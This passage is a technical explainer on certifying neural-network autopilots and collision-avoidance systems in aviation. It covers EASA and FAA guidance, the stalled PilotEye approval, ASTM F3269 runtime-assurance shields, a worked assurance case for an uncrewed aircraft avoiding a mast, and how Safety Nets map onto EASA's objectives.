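The draft rules do not yet cover an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of its guidance. The guidance did not include reinforcement learning or Level 3 until Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) describes as opening the way to operations with no human user present. A compressed collision-avoidance table that advises a pilot is much closer to what the draft rules cover.

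### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The FAA works with individual applicants to gain experience before it writes detailed guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates learned AI, which engineers finish training before it enters service, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. The network proofs described earlier all assume fixed weights, so they would no longer apply to a network once learning in flight changed a weight.

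The FAA has also supported a framework called the Overarching Properties, which lets an applicant propose its own method of showing compliance. Luettig and colleagues explain the three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete for what people want the system to do.
- Correctness: the system behaves as defined in foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

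Agreement with the score table is evidence of a compressed network's correctness but not of intent, because the table itself may give a bad advisory. Luettig and colleagues tried both the European approach, EASA's objectives, and the American one, the Overarching Properties, on their network for identifying LEDs. Many of EASA's objectives did not apply because they concern how people interact with AI. Using the Overarching Properties, they found several weaknesses in the case for the network.

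The FAA's approach is flexible, but manufacturers know less in advance about what evidence will be enough. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that both authorities were still developing guidance.

Industry is writing a standard that both could use, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. Luettig and colleagues reported in 2024 that it would first cover less critical functions and supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming, using its earlier designation, AS6983.

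Neither of the two main kinds of network in this field fits that first scope well. A network that compresses a score table is trained by supervised learning, but the FAA classes a misleading collision-avoidance advisory as hazardous, so its criticality is not low. A learned autopilot is usually trained by reinforcement learning and may be even more critical.

### The traffic detector awaiting approval

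Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have approved a neural network for a safety-critical function on a civil aircraft. The X-62A flights were experimental military tests with a human pilot aboard, so they do not count as such approvals.

The leading candidate is PilotEye, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean and the US avionics manufacturer Avidyne. Its network searches camera images for aircraft, drones and birds and alerts the pilot, but it does not choose or fly a manoeuvre. According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft type. EASA was to validate the approval at the same time.

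The expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that the company expected approval by early 2025. In October 2025, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, described the system as still undergoing certification. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager said that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026.

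In January 2026, the defence company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean and described its technologies as "certified", but named no certificate or authority. This description is too vague to be evidence of an approval, and five years after the application, neither authority seems to have announced one.

Approval of PilotEye would be an important first but a limited precedent. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gives PilotEye's target as software Level C, below the Level B that a hazardous failure condition normally requires. Christensen and colleagues cite studies showing that some machine-learning systems, including one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional development processes up to Level C, but they write that more critical functions need dedicated methods.

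The detector's range also limits what an approval would show. Aerospace Testing International reports that it can detect a Cessna 172 at two miles and a small drone at a few hundred yards. If two light aircraft close at 400 ft/s, the pilot has about 26 seconds from detection at two miles. If a drone is hovering 300 yards ahead of an aircraft flying at 200 ft/s, the pilot has 4.5 seconds. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see, recognise and avoid traffic. An alert should shorten the search, but the pilot would still have little chance of avoiding the drone. Avidyne plans to connect the system to an autopilot eventually, which would remove some of the delay but require a much stronger safety case.

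Accounts differ on whether aircraft already use neural networks for less critical work. Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft had no AI components, not even for entertainment. Avidyne's Dan Schwinn told Aerospace Testing International that neural networks had analysed engine data but had not performed a critical task in real time. He may have meant analysis on the ground or work outside commercial aviation.

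### Moving the assurance effort to the shield

A manufacturer may not need to convince the authority that a network is always right if a shield can catch its mistakes. ASTM International first issued F3269, an industry standard for this arrangement, for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and widened it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. The standard calls the untrusted component the "complex function" and surrounds it with simpler ones.

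| Component | Job | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function, such as a learned autopilot | Flies the aircraft in normal conditions | It cannot disable or corrupt the other components, and it needs rescuing no more often than assumed |
| Input manager | Checks sensor data before the monitor uses it | It catches data that are old, frozen or inconsistent |
| Safety monitor | Decides when the complex function must lose control | It acts early enough everywhere in the operational design domain |
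| Switch | Transfers control | It works on demand and does not transfer control needlessly |
| Recovery function | Flies the backup manoeuvre | It succeeds from every state in which the monitor may call on it |

In this design, the safety argument depends mostly on the four simpler components, which need the level of assurance that the hazard requires. The complex function can then have a lower level of assurance. Engineers can also retrain it without repeating the proof about the shield, provided the new version can send only commands that the proof already covers.

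The complex function still needs some evidence of its own, because the shield may not work every time. Suppose the target for a hazardous failure is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If the autopilot needs rescuing once in 100 hours, the shield may fail at most once in 100,000 rescues. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300,000 rescues without a failure. The 1,670 successful test pull-ups of Auto GCAS support a claim of at most about one failure in 560 rescues. That evidence would be enough to meet the target only if the autopilot needed rescuing less than once in about 18,000 hours.

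A proof can provide strong evidence about the shield's logic, but it doesn't cover a broken sensor or a stuck control surface. If the same fault can mislead the autopilot and disable the shield, engineers cannot multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent. Even if engineers follow F3269, approval still depends on the authority accepting both the standard and the evidence for the specific aircraft.

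### An example argument for one aircraft

An assurance case sets out a safety claim, the reasoning behind it and the evidence. Christensen and colleagues describe one that Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues drew up in 2022 for a Safety Net version of ACAS Xu. It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its evidence. The example here is a simpler, hypothetical case in which an uncrewed survey aircraft with an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning must keep clear of a tall mast.

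The manufacturer claims that, within the stated domain, the aircraft will stay at least 500 ft from the mast whatever the learned autopilot commands, with a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A reviewer should first ask whether this covers the harm that matters, since it doesn't mention other aircraft, people on the ground or a crash elsewhere. The manufacturer also has to justify the 500 ft distance and the "hazardous" classification that led to the failure-rate target.

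The operational design domain for the example includes:

- airspeed from 180 to 220 ft/s
- wind up to 30 kn
- no ice on the wings
- at least 30° of bank available, and a roll rate of at least 10° per second
- position errors up to 100 ft, from data no more than half a second old
- one mast, with clear airspace around it.

The reviewer should look for missing conditions and for combinations that the aircraft cannot fly. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about an operation into a domain for the network. A shield reduces this problem because the shield's safety depends mainly on the aircraft's domain. The network's domain still affects how often the shield has to act.

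Each limit needs evidence. The flight controls can enforce the airspeed range, and flight tests can establish the bank and roll rate. The tests should include the heaviest permitted load and the weakest permitted actuators. No control system can enforce the wind limit, so the reviewer should ask how the aircraft measures wind and what happens if it strengthens after takeoff. These limits determine how far from the centre of the mast the backup turn must begin:

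| Allowance added | Latest starting distance |
|---|---|
| 200 ft/s, already banked at 30°, no wind or error | 1,550 ft |
| Airspeed up to 220 ft/s | 1,690 ft |
| Position error and old data | 2,050 ft |
| Direct tailwind of 30 kn | 2,500 ft |
| Three seconds to roll into the turn | 3,320 ft |
| Monitor that checks ten times a second | 3,340 ft |

The realistic distance is more than twice the ideal one, so a shield that used the ideal distance would fail on this aircraft, even though its proof would be valid for a perfect one.

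The proof must show that the backup manoeuvre works from the switching distance and stays safe afterwards. If the backup is a level turn that continues as a circle, the aircraft can circle safely indefinitely in still air. In a 30 kn wind, however, each circle takes about 75 seconds at 220 ft/s and carries the aircraft about 3,800 ft downwind. An aircraft that begins the turn at the last permitted moment misses the mast at first, but can drift to within 200 ft of the mast's centre about 70 seconds after reaching full bank. The backup should therefore turn the aircraft until it is heading away from the mast and then fly straight, which requires enough clear airspace.

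The reviewer should check that the theorem covers this whole manoeuvre, including the wind, and that a direct tailwind is the worst case. The software on board must also match the model, including its time steps and rounding. If engineers used an AI tool to help write the proof, someone needs to check the proof independently. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, but should be qualified if a safety activity relies on it without such checks.

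The sensor evidence has to show that errors stay within the 100 ft limit with the required probability. A navigation receiver's accuracy figure often covers only 95% of measurements. If errors followed a normal distribution and 95% were within 100 ft, a limit exceeded only once in 10 million measurements would be about 270 ft. Large errors can be more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts. The reviewer should also ask about jamming, false signals and faults that affect both the shield and the autopilot.

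Flight tests then check the model against the aircraft. If 300 backup turns succeed under representative conditions, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% fail, which is far from enough to support the claim by itself. The tests are more useful for comparing the measured roll, radius and drift with the predictions. Engineers should concentrate them at the edges of the domain, where there is least room for error. Five limits with two extremes each give 32 combinations of extremes. Reviewers should expect tests with aggressive and rapidly changing commands as well as normal flying, since the load-factor overshoots on the X-62A appeared when a pilot pushed against the limits. The manufacturer also needs to report needless interventions.

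Monitoring in service continues this comparison. A fleet of 20 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, logs 10,000 hours. If no aircraft entered the zone in that year, operators could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. They should therefore also record smaller warning signs, such as a backup turn wider than predicted or an autopilot that triggers the shield more often than assumed.

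EASA suggests asking how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data, misuse and cyber threats after deployment. The reviewer should also ask who must act on the records and what result would ground the fleet. If engineers retrain the autopilot, they must re-establish its intervention rate.

### How Safety Nets map onto EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues match their Safety Net, which stores corrections wherever the network disagrees with the score table, to 11 objectives in EASA's Issue 02. The mapping is their own interpretation, and EASA has not endorsed it. Objectives with codes beginning LM concern the trained model, and those beginning IMP concern the version that runs in the finished system.

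| Objectives | What EASA asks for | The researchers' answer | What a reviewer should challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | Bounds on performance with new inputs, and a check of those bounds | No errors at any grid point after correction | Behaviour between grid points |
| LM-09 | Performance on a test set | An exact result for every grid point | How often real encounters fall near each point |
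| LM-10, IMP-11 | Verification against requirements | Comparison with the whole table | Whether the table is a safe requirement, and whether the aircraft's computer gives the same answers |
| LM-12, IMP-09 | Stable behaviour throughout the domain | The comparison includes every grid point | Whether a small sensor error can change the advisory |
| LM-13, IMP-10 | Robustness in adverse conditions | Complete coverage inside the domain and range checks at its edges | What protects the aircraft after the system rejects an input |
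| LM-16, IMP-12 | Complete verification | A count of all inputs checked | Whether the grid represents the real domain |

LM-10 is the strongest match, because the table gives the required answer at every grid point. IMP-11 needs more work, because the timing tests ran on a workstation, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the comparison on its own equipment.

The match with LM-04 is weaker because the objective concerns how well a model handles new inputs, while the Safety Net avoids new inputs by rounding each measurement to a grid point. The researchers leave a guarantee for continuous inputs to future work.

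Their answer on robustness also depends on a domain that is much too narrow for service. They propose range checks to detect inputs outside it, but HCAS covers only one speed, so a strict check would reject nearly every real encounter. The concept of operations is limited to Class C airspace, where air traffic control separates airliners from other traffic, and it requires every aircraft to broadcast its position through ADS-B. The pilot must also judge whether an advisory is safe before following it, which uses part of the five seconds that TCAS II allows for a response.

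Proposed Issue 03 splits LM-04 into a bound engineers estimate in advance and a check they carry out afterwards. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net satisfies the second part, but acknowledge that, for large networks, the usual statistical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first. They leave a full mapping until EASA finalises the document. Even if EASA accepted all 11 answers, an applicant would still have much of the case to make, because Issue 02 also covers the safety assessment, information security, explanations for users and human factors.

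### Prove the network, trust a shield or keep the table

If engineers can prove that the network itself never gives a dangerous command within its domain, nothing has to override it, so there is no switching logic to fail and no needless intervention. This works best for a small network with few inputs and a precise specification, such as one that advises on vertical manoeuvres. However, proofs have succeeded only under narrow assumptions, and researchers who searched the full speed range found that the early ACAS Xu networks caused collisions. Engineers also have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

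A shield suits large or frequently changing controllers, and it can protect against mistakes that nobody anticipated, but only if its backup manoeuvre is safe. There may be no safe manoeuvre left in the last seconds before a collision, and a sudden climb or turn close to a runway may create a new danger. The case for a shield is therefore strongest where the aircraft has room to recover and engineers can measure how it responds. The case needs more evidence where an intruder can move unpredictably.

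For collision avoidance on airliners, the strongest case at present is for keeping the conventional table. ACAS Xa already has an approved standard, and engineers can inspect what each entry in its table means. Both the table and a network trained to copy it need evidence that their advisories are safe, but the network also needs evidence that it copies the table accurately. Saving memory justifies that extra work only if the table will not fit and simpler compression is not enough. A network is easiest to justify on small uncrewed aircraft, where horizontal manoeuvres make the table much larger and computing equipment may be limited.

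Engineers can also combine the methods. A review cited by Christensen and colleagues found no single method sufficient for machine learning at every level of criticality. Engineers could prove the network safe in common encounters and use a shield for the rest, so the shield would rarely have to intervene.

A learned autopilot has no lookup table to fall back on. The alternative is a conventional autopilot, which authorities already know how to approve, so the manufacturer also has to show that the learned controller's benefits justify the additional evidence it requires.
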